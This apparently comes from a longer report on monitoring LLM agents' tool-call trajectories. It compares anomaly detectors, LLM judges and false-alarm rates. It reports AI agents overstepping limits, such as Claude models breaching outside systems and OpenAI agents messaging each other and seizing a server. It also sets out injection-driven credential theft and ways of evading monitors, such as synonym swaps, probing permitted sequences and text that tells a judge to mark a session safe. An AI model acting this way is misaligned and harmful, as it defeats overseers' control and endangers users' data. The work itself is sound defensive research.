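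The earliest incidents took place in April, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, and two of the three organisations had not noticed. The cybersecurity firm Rescana reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, confirmed the incidents the next day and sent notices on 27 July.

For about three months, the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had checked for it. The models should not have had internet access, so their connections were an example of the new-destination signal. A network log could have shown these connections without the transcripts. According to Rescana, the models wrongly assumed that every system they could reach was part of the test. A reviewer searching the transcripts for an admission of wrongdoing might therefore have found nothing.

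This signal is much weaker when an agent is allowed to use the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so detecting those actions would have required knowing which sites and actions the task permitted.

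Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the suspicious transcripts. SecurityBrief US reports that the company now plans to monitor transcripts and network activity more broadly.

| Event | Who noticed, and when | Revealing record | Signal present | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents begin leaving messages, 12 May | OpenAI, around 26 May | Not disclosed | Messages between agents | About 2 weeks |
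| Agents gain control of the package server, 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | The server's accounts and settings, checked after an outage | Sudden volume | 9 days |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | Hugging Face, probably by 13 July | Security records | Several, not specified | About 2 days |
| The same intrusion | OpenAI, 20 July | Files the agents had saved outside | Unusual identity-related calls | 9 days |
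| Claude models breach outside systems, from April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Test transcripts | New destinations | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems that OpenAI had already found with a model it was using internally for long tasks. It explains that persistence gives such a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not covered, then added "trajectory-level monitoring", among other measures, before restoring limited access.

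Monitoring an agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it takes during a task, can reveal a problem that no single step would. The support agent has permission to read tickets, read the configuration file and send data to a web address, but in session A it does all three in a suspicious order. The shop's three-condition rule is a simple form of trajectory monitoring. A language model can look for patterns that nobody has written into a rule.

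OpenAI previously monitored models' reasoning mainly during internal coding work, not during research tests like the one that led to the attack. It has since extended this monitoring to tests and training for its most advanced models. The monitors examine a model's written reasoning, its tool calls and the order of its actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If the staff it calls can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity, whereas on 27 June staff let the test continue.

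OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were often open about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues report that one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its reasoning. However, OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack and gave no false positive rate, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim.

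OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews tool calls before they run if they require extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. It could have stopped those actions, whereas a monitor that reads the log afterwards can only limit further damage.

The shop could use a similar reviewer to check `http_post` calls before they run. Monitoring the agent's reasoning would be harder, because Claude Code omits the model's extended thinking from even its most complete logs. The monitor would have to rely on messages, tool calls and results.

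## How does a detector learn what normal tool use looks like, and how well does it work?

The shop's three-condition rule catches sessions A and B because someone anticipated that kind of theft, but an attacker may find a route that no rule describes. A detector can instead learn the agent's normal behavior from harmless sessions.

### Counting unseen sequences

The method is much older than AI agents. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tried to detect when an attacker had subverted a Unix program. They recorded the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. A complete run is likely to contain a new sequence of calls, but short sequences were very consistent. The researchers therefore stored the short sequences from normal runs and counted how many of those in a new run were missing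 from the store.

The same approach works on tool calls. Suppose the shop stores every window of three consecutive calls from its normal sessions. The normal session has five calls and therefore three windows:

1. `list_tickets`, `read_ticket`, `read_customer`
2. `read_ticket`, `read_customer`, `draft_reply`
3. `read_customer`, `draft_reply`, `send_reply`

Session A has six calls and four windows:

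| Window in session A | In the store? |
|---|---|
| `list_tickets`, `read_ticket`, `read_customer` | Yes |
| `read_ticket`, `read_customer`, `read_config` | No |
| `read_customer`, `read_config`, `http_post` | No |
| `read_config`, `http_post`, `send_reply` | No |

Three of the four windows are new, so session A scores 75%. Session B has the same three windows as a normal session, so it scores 0%. No threshold would catch session B, because the method ignores arguments. Forrest and colleagues left out arguments and timing to see how well the simplest version would work, and accepted that some intrusions might show up only in that information.

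Storing whole windows is a refinement from *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998). The 1996 version stored pairs, recording which calls came one place after each call, two places after, and so on. With a range of two places, session A contains nine pairs, six of them new, so the two versions produce similar results here.

Harmless sessions can also contain new windows. If a customer lookup times out and the agent repeats `read_customer`, two of that session's four windows are new, a score of 50%. A long session can also score low despite containing suspicious windows. If session A continued with harmless work until it had 100 calls, its three suspicious windows would be about 3% of the total. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore also measured how closely a new window matches the stored ones, which doesn't depend on session length. In session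 A, the window `read_customer`, `read_config`, `http_post` differs from its nearest stored match in two places, while no window in the session with the repeated lookup differs in more than one.

Forrest and colleagues learned what was normal for sendmail, a program that delivers email, by sending it 112 artificial messages of many kinds. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs of calls within windows of six. When the researchers compared other programs with sendmail's recorded pairs, about 5% to 32% of the pairs did not match. The method also detected several known attacks on sendmail and on a printing program. Sendmail was easy to model because it does one job in a limited number of ways, which is true of some agents but not others.

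### A firewall that limits order and arguments

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies this idea to agents and adds limits on arguments. Its program, Praetor, sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call before it runs. Praetor compares the call with a finite automaton, a fixed set of states and the permitted moves between them.

Praetor builds the automaton from harmless sessions. Each state consists of the latest tool and up to three tools before it. A move from one state to another is allowed only if it occurred in those sessions, and Praetor drops states with fewer than three recorded moves out of them because it has too little data on them. It then sets limits on the arguments for each move:

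- A number must lie between the smallest and largest values seen, with 5% of slack at each end.
- An argument with a few fixed options must have a value seen before.
- Free text must be close in meaning to earlier text. A small language model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Praetor accepts a new text if its embedding is near enough to the average of the old ones.

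In the shop's normal sessions, `draft_reply` is the only call that follows `read_customer`. Praetor would therefore block `read_config` in session A, and the agent would never see the password.

Session B follows permitted moves throughout, so only the limit on the recipient's address could stop it. Customers' addresses vary so much that a limit loose enough to admit new customers would probably admit the outsider too. A list of previously seen addresses would block every new customer. Praetor compares arguments only with past values, so unlike the three-condition rule, it can't check the recipient against the customer's record.

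A detector could do better by tracking where each argument came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a program that records whether a value appeared in the user's request, in a trusted tool result or in an untrusted one. If the outsider's address came from the ticket and not from the customer database, the record would show that. But the record would look the same if an honest customer asked for a reply at a different address.

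### How well the firewall worked

Dang took harmless sessions from one public collection, ToolBench, and simulated attacks from another, Agent Security Bench. The test made 1,000 attempts with each of five kinds of attack in each scenario. These are the results for three structured workflows, which were customer service, database administration and operating-system tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
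|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| A filter that screens prompts for hidden instructions | 32.9% |
| A scanner that checks each tool call separately | 12.8% |
| Praetor | 2.2% |
| Praetor and the scanner together | 0.8% |

Praetor therefore prevented about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the scanner prevented about 84%. The difference was greatest for thefts spread over several calls. Praetor stopped all 3,000 of these, but the scanner let 35.0% through because each call looked harmless by itself.

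Some of the attacks were easy to detect. In the customer service scenario, 42% of the multi-step attempts ended with a tool the agent never normally used, so a plain list of allowed tools would have stopped them. The attacks and the harmless sessions also came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The results come from one researcher's test of their own program on simulated attacks.

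Praetor broke two of 100 harmless tasks by blocking a necessary call. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7.0%. The rate fell to 0.2% when Dang expanded the collection of harmless sessions from 500 to 5,000, which suggests that most mistakes came from unusual but legitimate sequences. The check added 2.2 milliseconds per call, mostly to compute embeddings.

An automaton that tracks more previous calls can block more attacks, but it can also break more harmless tasks. Dang designed attacks that begin with normal calls and end with a harmful one. All of them succeeded when the automaton tracked one previous call, 45% succeeded when it tracked two, and none succeeded when it tracked three. Tracking four calls raised the share of broken harmless tasks to 3.2%, and tracking five raised it to 7.1%, because any given longer history occurs less often in the harmless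 sessions and Praetor drops rare histories.

Praetor's limits on free text are its weak point. Dang used a program that swaps words for synonyms to alter 500 malicious arguments, and 18% of them got past Praetor. Switching to a different embedding model reduced this only to 16.5%. Requiring an exact match for sensitive arguments, such as file paths and database queries, reduced it to 0.4%, but this depends on someone maintaining a complete list of sensitive arguments.

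These limits matter because an attacker can learn the permitted order of calls by trial and error. In another test, a simulated attacker tried 100 calls and watched which ones Praetor blocked, which revealed 88% of the permitted moves, including those that led to the most sensitive tools. The limits on arguments still kept the attacker's success rate to 1.2%.

An attacker can also do harm using only permitted moves, for example by making the agent repeat one allowed call 100 times. Dang recommends adding rate limits to prevent this. *ClawSentry* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an agent's risk score after 10 calls to one tool within five seconds, or 20 within a minute. Fixed limits like these don't have to be learned from harmless sessions, but someone has to choose numbers that suit the agent.

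### Rules drawn from a gateway's records

Praetor treats each sequence as a whole, so it can misjudge tasks whose steps may come in any order. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of the same name that first splits sessions into smaller units. It uses records from a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and logs the input, output and order of the calls. The detector needs the content of the tool calls but not the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company may not have if somebody else built the agent.

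TraceAegis uses past sessions to identify which tools depend on earlier ones and which are interchangeable. In one example, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order. TraceAegis splits this session into two units, one from the symptoms to orthopaedics and one from the symptoms to psychiatry, so it doesn't need past examples of every combination of departments.

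Next, a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred. From sessions about knees and arms, for instance, it writes a rule that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new session if any unit is new. If all the units are familiar, it checks the conditions, so it would flag a session in which the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

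In session A, the step from `read_customer` to `read_config` would be new. Session B would pass the first stage but could fail the second if the language model had written a rule that replies go to the address in the customer's record. The model might not have written that rule, but the rules are in plain language, so the shop could read them and add it.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that files purchase requests for a car maker. They generated 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions for each agent. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order but contents that didn't fit together.

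They report results as F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and is low if either precision or recall is low. In the six-session example with a threshold of 3, precision was 50% and recall was 100%, so F1 is 0.67.

TraceAegis's best F1 was 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. Language models that judged the same sessions without the rules scored at best 0.865 and 0.846. The rules helped most with sessions like B, which had a familiar order but the wrong contents. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 148 of the 150 hospital sessions of this kind, while DeepSeek-V3 alone caught 113.

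The rules sometimes also caused more false alarms. With Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, they raised recall for the purchasing agent from 35% to 71% but lowered precision from 98% to 77%. If the test had equal numbers of harmless and abnormal sessions, as the published figures suggest, even the best scores correspond to false positive rates of roughly 3% and 6%.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers attacked the agent, in one case by hiding instructions in a configuration file so that it wrote its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 sessions with an altered sequence. This test is closer to real use than the generated sessions, but the testers designed the attacks for the experiment, and the researchers give no false positive rate.

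### Neural networks trained on sessions

A neural network can learn its own description of normal behaviour, so nobody has to choose a window length or write conditions. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a small network that reads an agent's steps in order. After each step, it updates a summary of the session that is always 128 numbers long. A second part of the network then reconstructs all the steps from the summary alone. The network is trained on harmless sessions, so it reconstructs them well and unusual ones badly, and the size of the error shows how unusual a session is.

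Reconstruction can miss a sensible sequence of steps that has nothing to do with the task. Trajectory Guard therefore turns the task description into 128 numbers as well. Training moves these numbers closer to the summary of the session that carried out the task and away from the summaries of other sessions. At the shop, this could reveal an agent that was asked about a late parcel but spent the session editing customer accounts. In Advani's test, the F1 score was 0.75 for reconstruction alone, 0.82 for matching tasks to sessions, and 0.92 for both together.

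Simpler methods that average all the steps of a session scored at most 0.69. One bad step hardly changes an average over many good ones.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 harmless sessions. For the test, Advani had GPT-5 create anomalies by adding one to three wrong steps to other harmless sessions. In one example, an agent that was changing a phone customer's contract also searched for new apps to download. Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.88 on one collection of sessions and 0.94 on another. Each check took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 161 milliseconds on a CPU.

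These anomalies are out of place but don't much resemble attacks. Adding steps also makes a session longer, which might have made the anomalies easier for the network to detect. Advani therefore also tested it on two outside collections: 3,802 sessions from a security benchmark and 184 logs of failures in multi-agent systems. Recall was 86% on the first and 92% on the second. However, neither collection contained harmless sessions, so the tests couldn't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have had a recall of 100%.

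Trajectory Guard does worse on long sessions because its summary of a session stays the same size however many steps the session has. Its F1 was 0.96 for sessions with two to five steps and 0.87 for those with more than ten. The support agent's sessions are short enough to avoid this problem, but a coding agent can make hundreds of calls in one session.

An analyst who receives an alert about a session with hundreds of calls also needs to know where to look. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model with 4 billion parameters to identify the first faulty step. The researchers started with 34,436 sessions without faults and made faulty copies of 31,742 of them. In each copy, a language model changed one step and then continued from there, as an agent would after a mistake. This method labelled each fault's location automatically, and 94.5% of the locations were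 right in a sample of 500 that people checked.

The trained model, also called TrajAD, reached an F1 of 82%, compared with 70% for the same model before training. The difference was much larger for finding the fault. TrajAD identified the right step and described the error recognisably in 54% of cases, compared with 6% before training. None of the four untrained models exceeded 10%. An untrained model twice the size did no better than the small one.

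The faults were all mistakes rather than attacks. They included wrong arguments, pointless loops and carrying on after the task was finished. The main test used the same 13 tasks as the training, which can inflate scores. When the researchers left one whole field out of the training, F1 in that field was 83%, almost the same as with it included, but the share of faults located fell from 53% to 38%.

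The researchers suggest that an agent could go back to the step before the fault and try again. That would help an agent stuck in a loop. In session A, the agent would have to go back before `http_post` ran, but TrajAD checks a session only at intervals, so it might detect the fault too late.

### General language models as judges

The shop could also skip the training and ask a general language model, which needs no baseline, to read each transcript and report anything suspicious. This judge can tell from the ticket that one customer's details went to somebody else and explain why that is wrong, so it could catch session B without a rule about recipients.

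Advani ran four judges and Trajectory Guard on the same altered sessions:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Delay per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 93% | 98% | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini | 89% | 97% | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 94% | 91% | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp | 77% | 94% | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 80% | 82% | 0.81 | 892 ms |

The best judge was slightly more accurate than the trained network but took almost 20 times as long. Judges did worse in the other two comparisons, with F1 between 0.51 and 0.87 on the hospital and purchasing sessions and at most 0.70 in the test of TrajAD. Anyone can see that an app search in the middle of a contract change is odd, but recognising a wrong department or a redundant step may require knowing how that particular agent works. TraceAegis's rules provide some of that knowledge, which is probably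 why the same models did better with them.

All these judges are small or at least a year old. A current large model would probably be more accurate, though also more expensive.

A delay of 0.6 seconds per session hardly matters if the judge reads the log afterwards. To prevent a theft, the judge has to approve each call before the call runs. In session A that would add about 3.6 seconds over six calls, compared with 13 milliseconds for Praetor. A customer waiting for an email wouldn't notice, but an agent that makes 300 calls would spend three minutes waiting for the judge.

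The amount of text the judge reads grows faster than the number of calls, because each check includes the earlier steps. If all steps are the same length and the judge rereads the whole transcript at every call, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 steps' worth of text in a session of six calls and 5,050 in a session of 100.

If another company runs the judge, that company also receives every secret and home address in the transcript. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenWall, a program meant to reduce both the cost and the exposure. It examines text only when the text is about to have an effect, such as entering the agent's long-term memory or a tool's arguments. Simple rules handle the obvious cases, a small model on the same machine judges the rest, and only the difficult cases go to a larger model elsewhere.

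In a test with 88 simulated attacks, 12.5% succeeded against TokenWall and 14.7% against the best of the other defences. The difference is about two attacks, too few to show that TokenWall is safer. It was clearly faster, at 17 seconds per attack case compared with 64. It let 37 of 38 harmless cases through and added 0.69 seconds to each. But TokenWall asked a person to decide in a third of the attack cases, and another language model, GPT-5.5, judged which attacks had succeeded.

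### Judges that read hostile text

A judge reads the same ticket as the agent, so hidden instructions in the ticket can influence the judge too. An attacker could write that the session is an authorised security test and that reviewers should mark it as safe. A judge might recognise the deception even if the agent did not, especially if the two are different models with different instructions. But the judge's accuracy on sessions that GPT-5 altered is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on text written to deceive it.

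TokenWall infers the user's intent only from trusted sources, such as the owner's requests. It treats retrieved documents and tool results as evidence to examine, never as a statement of that intent. This reduces the danger, but the small model still has to read the hostile text.

Another option is to keep free text away from the judge. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes this for agents that exchange messages with outside agents. One filter converts incoming messages into a fixed set of fields before the assistant reads them. Another decides which private data may go out, and it never receives the outside messages, so their senders can't influence it. The shop could similarly give its judge the tool names, the recipient's address and the address in the customer's record, but not the ticket. The judge would then have no free text that could mislead it, but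 still enough information to catch session B. In session A, it would receive the strange calls but not the hidden instructions that came before them.

Persuasion doesn't work on an automaton like Praetor's, but an attacker can look for tool arguments that stay within its limits, as the synonym test showed.

### Comparing the results

| Detector | What it learns from | Anomalies in the test | Main result | Time |
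|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sequences (Forrest and colleagues) | System calls from 112 test emails | Known attacks on a mail program; other programs | 5–32% mismatches for other programs | 1,250 system calls per second, after the run |
| Praetor (Dang) | 400 harmless sessions | Simulated attacks | 2.2% of attacks succeed; 2.0% of harmless tasks fail | 2.2 ms per call |
| TraceAegis | Gateway records of two agents | Sessions made by the researchers; a company's own test attacks | F1 of 0.965 and 0.936 | Not reported |
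| Trajectory Guard (Advani) | 5,752 harmless sessions | Steps added by GPT-5 | F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 | 32 ms per session |
| TrajAD | About 57,000 sessions, half of them faulty | Mistakes added by a language model | F1 of 82%; faulty step found in 54% | Not reported |
| General models as judges (Advani) | Nothing specific to the agent | Steps added by GPT-5 | F1 of 0.81 to 0.95 | 557–892 ms per session |
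| TokenWall (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing specific to the agent | 88 simulated attacks | 12.5% of attacks succeed; 1 of 38 harmless cases stopped | 0.69 s added per harmless case |

The table can't show which detector is best, because the tests used different agents and different definitions of an anomaly, and an attack success rate measures something different from F1. Only Trajectory Guard and the four judges in Advani's comparison were tested on the same sessions. Most of the F1 scores also come from tests in which about half the sessions were abnormal, and precision would be lower where attacks are rare.

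Almost all the anomalies were synthetic. The company's attacks on its own agent were the closest to real attacks, but they were used to test only TraceAegis. There is much stronger evidence that these detectors can detect departures from a familiar pattern than that they can detect an attacker who has studied the pattern.

### Fixed workflows and open-ended agents

Dang also tried Praetor on two agents with less predictable work. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research assistant, compared with 1.5% against the customer service agent. Praetor did about as badly with the research assistant as the simple scanner had on the structured workflows.

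Part of the reason is the number of possible sequences. The customer service agent had 15 tools, so there are 15^5, or about 759,000, possible sequences of five calls. Its automaton allowed 142 of them, or 0.02%. The research assistant had 64 tools, which makes about a billion possible five-call sequences. Nobody could collect enough sessions to see every legitimate sequence. A strict detector would therefore block useful work, and a looser one would leave more room for attacks.

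The purpose of a call is also harder to judge. A research agent routinely fetches pages from unfamiliar sites, so a new address is weak evidence of a problem. Even a sequence that looks suspicious, such as reading a configuration file and then contacting a server, may be part of a coding agent's job.

Agents may still be more regular than they seem. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports that the sessions in each of twelve public collections fit into an automaton with between 7 and 43 states. The automata reproduced almost everything in sessions that the researchers had held back, scoring at least 0.997 out of 1. They also helped to predict which runs would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.94. But a permissive automaton will reproduce new harmless sessions easily and might permit an attack just as easily. Predicting which runs will fail is also different from detecting which ones have been hijacked.

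An owner can make an open-ended agent easier to monitor by splitting its work between separate agents. Instead of running one agent that both answers tickets and researches new suppliers, the shop could run two, each with its own tools and baseline. The ticket agent would then stay predictable, and the research agent wouldn't need access to customers' records.

### When the baseline goes out of date

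A baseline describes how an agent behaved when the organization collected the sessions. Forrest and colleagues built a separate baseline for each program, software version and configuration. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model and prompt, and the organization may change either without changing the rest of the software.

Suppose the shop adds an instruction to the prompt to check the status of an order before drafting a reply. Normal sessions now contain a call to `check_order` between `read_customer` and `draft_reply`. Each has six calls and four windows, three of them new, so every harmless session scores 75%, the same as session A. The measure based on the nearest stored window also gives the harmless sessions and session A the same result.

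A new model can have a similar effect even if the prompt stays the same. It might read several tickets before answering any, repeat a failed lookup where the old model gave up, or send short replies without drafting them first. None of this is a sign of compromise, but the detector's training data, which came from the old model, has no examples of it.

Dang replaced 20% of an agent's tools at random and found that Praetor then broke 24.0% of harmless tasks. A person reviewed and approved 350 new sequences, and an update based on them lowered the figure to 3.8%. Dang estimates that the review would take 8.75 hours, or a minute and a half per sequence. The shop also has to recompute all of Praetor's limits on free text if the embedding model changes, because the old numbers become meaningless.

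The shop could avoid the review by letting the detector learn continuously from live sessions, but an attacker could then manipulate what it learns. Someone might send a series of tickets that give the agent an innocent reason to call `read_config`, wait until the detector treats the call as normal, and only then steal something. Praetor therefore learns a new sequence only after a person approves it. Dang also advises collecting the first baseline in an isolated test environment, with prompts written for the purpose.

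Artificial prompts also have a drawback, because real customers write things that nobody would think to include. Hofmeyr and colleagues collected normal behaviour in both ways, using artificial tests to study attacks and live use to study false alarms. The shop could combine the two by replaying old tickets to the new model in a test environment where `send_reply` sends nothing. Staff would check the sessions and build the new baseline from them before customers used the new model.

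The detector also has to compare each session with the right baseline. A log that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults normally names the model but leaves out the system prompt. If the shop adds the prompt's version number to each session's metadata, the detector can compare the session with others that used the same prompt, even though the log doesn't contain the prompt itself.

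## How many alarms are false when real attacks are rare?

Suppose the shop's support agent handles 100,000 sessions a day and attackers compromise 10 of them. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 10.7% for one detector. If the shop's detector had the same rates, it would flag about 8 of the 10 compromised sessions and about 10,700 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 0.07%, or about one real attack per 1,400 alarms. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 890 hours a day.

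With the same recall and false positive rate, the detector would have a precision of 98% on Zavrak's main collection, because 86% of the sessions there were attacks. Switching to the detector with the highest AUROC on that data would not help the shop much. Its recall was 92.7% and its false positive rate was 7.1%, so it would still raise about 7,100 false alarms a day.

### The base-rate argument

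*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to explain the problem. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, but only one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, and so do 9,999 of the healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is to ignore the base rate, which in this example is the share of people who have the disease.

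The same reasoning gives a formula for precision. Let N be the number of sessions, π the share that attackers compromise, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Then:

True alarms = N × π × R

False alarms = N × (1 − π) × F

Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

N cancels out, so a smaller shop would have fewer alarms but the same precision. When attacks are rare, 1 − π is almost 1, and precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, F. If the detector caught all 10 attacks instead of 8, precision would rise only from 0.07% to 0.09%. Halving F would double precision.

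Half the alarms are real when true and false alarms are equal in number, which requires F = πR / (1 − π). With the shop's numbers, F is about 0.008%, or one false alarm per 13,000 harmless sessions.

The 10 attacks a day used here is an assumption. As *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) points out, the real attack rate is probably low but unknown. The table shows how the result changes with the attack rate for the same detector.

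| Compromised sessions per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | False positive rate needed for half the alarms to be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10,700 | 0.007% | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 8 | 10,700 | 0.07% | 0.008% |
| 100 | 77 | 10,700 | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 769 | 10,600 | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 7,690 | 9,600 | 44% | 8.5% |

Even if attackers compromised one session in ten, most alarms would be false.

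Axelsson assumed a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 0.001% of harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson took 50% false alarms as the most a security officer could tolerate, and considered even that generous. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of people who ran power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would already have stopped trusting an alarm if half its warnings were false.

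### Tests with fewer attacks

Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent detectors, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor and Trajectory Guard. In test sets that contained both attacked and harmless sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the sessions. None of the evaluations varied that share.

The researchers then tested their own detectors and calculated precision at lower attack rates. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. When 0.1% were attacked, its precision fell to 0.4%.

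Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector checks. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to be hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were the difficult kind. A shop whose staff often ask the agent to read configuration files would get more false alarms than one whose agent only answers tickets.

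New tools can greatly increase the false alarm rate. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the detector on fields of work whose tools were not in its training data, it flagged 50% to 72% of harmless sessions, depending on the field. The shop should recheck its threshold on its own sessions after adding tools.

Some older security programs also perform poorly on agents. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested several on attacks that alter an agent's own stored state. STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls as Hofmeyr and colleagues did, flagged all 55 attacks. It also flagged 58 of 60 runs of natural agent activity, so its alarms barely distinguished the two.

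### A detector that flagged two-thirds of harmless traces

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026), a study of OpenTelemetry traces, reports a false positive rate of 66.7%. Its detector is a language model with 8 billion parameters and extra training on security material. Zavrak cites the study for the same rate but lists the detector as a kind of decision-tree program.

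The 66.7% false-positive rate comes from only 15 harmless traces, of which the model called ten malicious, five suspicious and none harmless. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. The model called 9 of 15 attacks malicious, a recall of 60%. Since it called harmless traces malicious at least as often as attacks, its alarms were no evidence of an attack.

Del Rosario blames the training data and estimates that 90% of it concerned attacks. The model seems to have learned that almost any series of steps is dangerous. When a routine queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model flagged it as data theft. Del Rosario then added instructions, with examples, explaining that most business workflows are harmless, but the results stayed exactly the same.

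The explanation is plausible but untested, because Del Rosario only proposes retraining the model on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces. The 90% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's list of training data sources, in which general examples of helpful answers make up about 18% of the data.

### Alarm figures from real deployments

As of October 2026, no company appears to have published the false positive rate of a detector for hijacked agents in everyday use. Uber and OpenAI have published related figures.

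*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that covers more than 10,000 agent sessions a day at Uber. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be real and 49% to be false. The remaining 17% correctly flagged activity that was not malicious, mainly by Uber's own security testers. Many false alerts came from complicated sessions, such as those analyzing a large body of code.

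A precision of 34% is far better than the shop's 0.07%, but the two are not directly comparable because the most common real alerts at Uber involved exposed credentials, which happen much more often than hijackings. Li and colleagues also do not report the number of alerts or of missed attacks, so readers cannot calculate the false positive rate or the recall.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. Even if all 1,000 moderate-severity alerts were false, their false positive rate would be at most about 0.01%, close to the rate the shop needs.

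However, a monitor can have a low alarm rate because it misses many incidents. OpenAI claims that this monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but that check doesn't cover incidents that no employee noticed.

### Narrow rules for high-impact tools

The shop can reduce false alarms by running the detector only where an attack would do the most damage. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 sessions call `http_post`, including 5 of the 10 compromised ones. If the detector's two rates stay the same, it raises about 4 true alarms and 21 false ones. Precision rises to about 16% because attacks are much more common among these 200 sessions. However, the detector won't check the sessions containing the other five attacks, including any like session B.

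Li and colleagues describe a rule used at Uber that checks prompts for strings that look like secrets and blocks them before they reach the agent. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the rule found 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. Six false matches in that many sessions is a very low rate, although the same string could have set off the rule more than once. They acknowledge that simple rules like this fail when recognising an attack requires understanding what a tool does or why the agent called it.

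Small tests cannot show that a rule's false positive rate is low enough. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a monitor with explicit rules raised no alarms on 50 harmless dialogues in each case study. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%, which would mean 6,000 false alarms a day at the shop. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.008%, the shop would have to run about 39,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

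### A cheap filter and a costlier check

Uber's detector first uses a cheap language model to screen every session and dismiss the clearly harmless ones. A more capable model then investigates the rest, and can look up known attack methods, company policies and the source code of the tools involved.

In a test with 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks, the two stages caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. When Li and colleagues removed the first stage, the share of attacks caught rose from 67% to about 80%, but there were two false alarms and the cost per task rose by 29%. The first stage therefore saved money but filtered out some real attacks before they reached the second.

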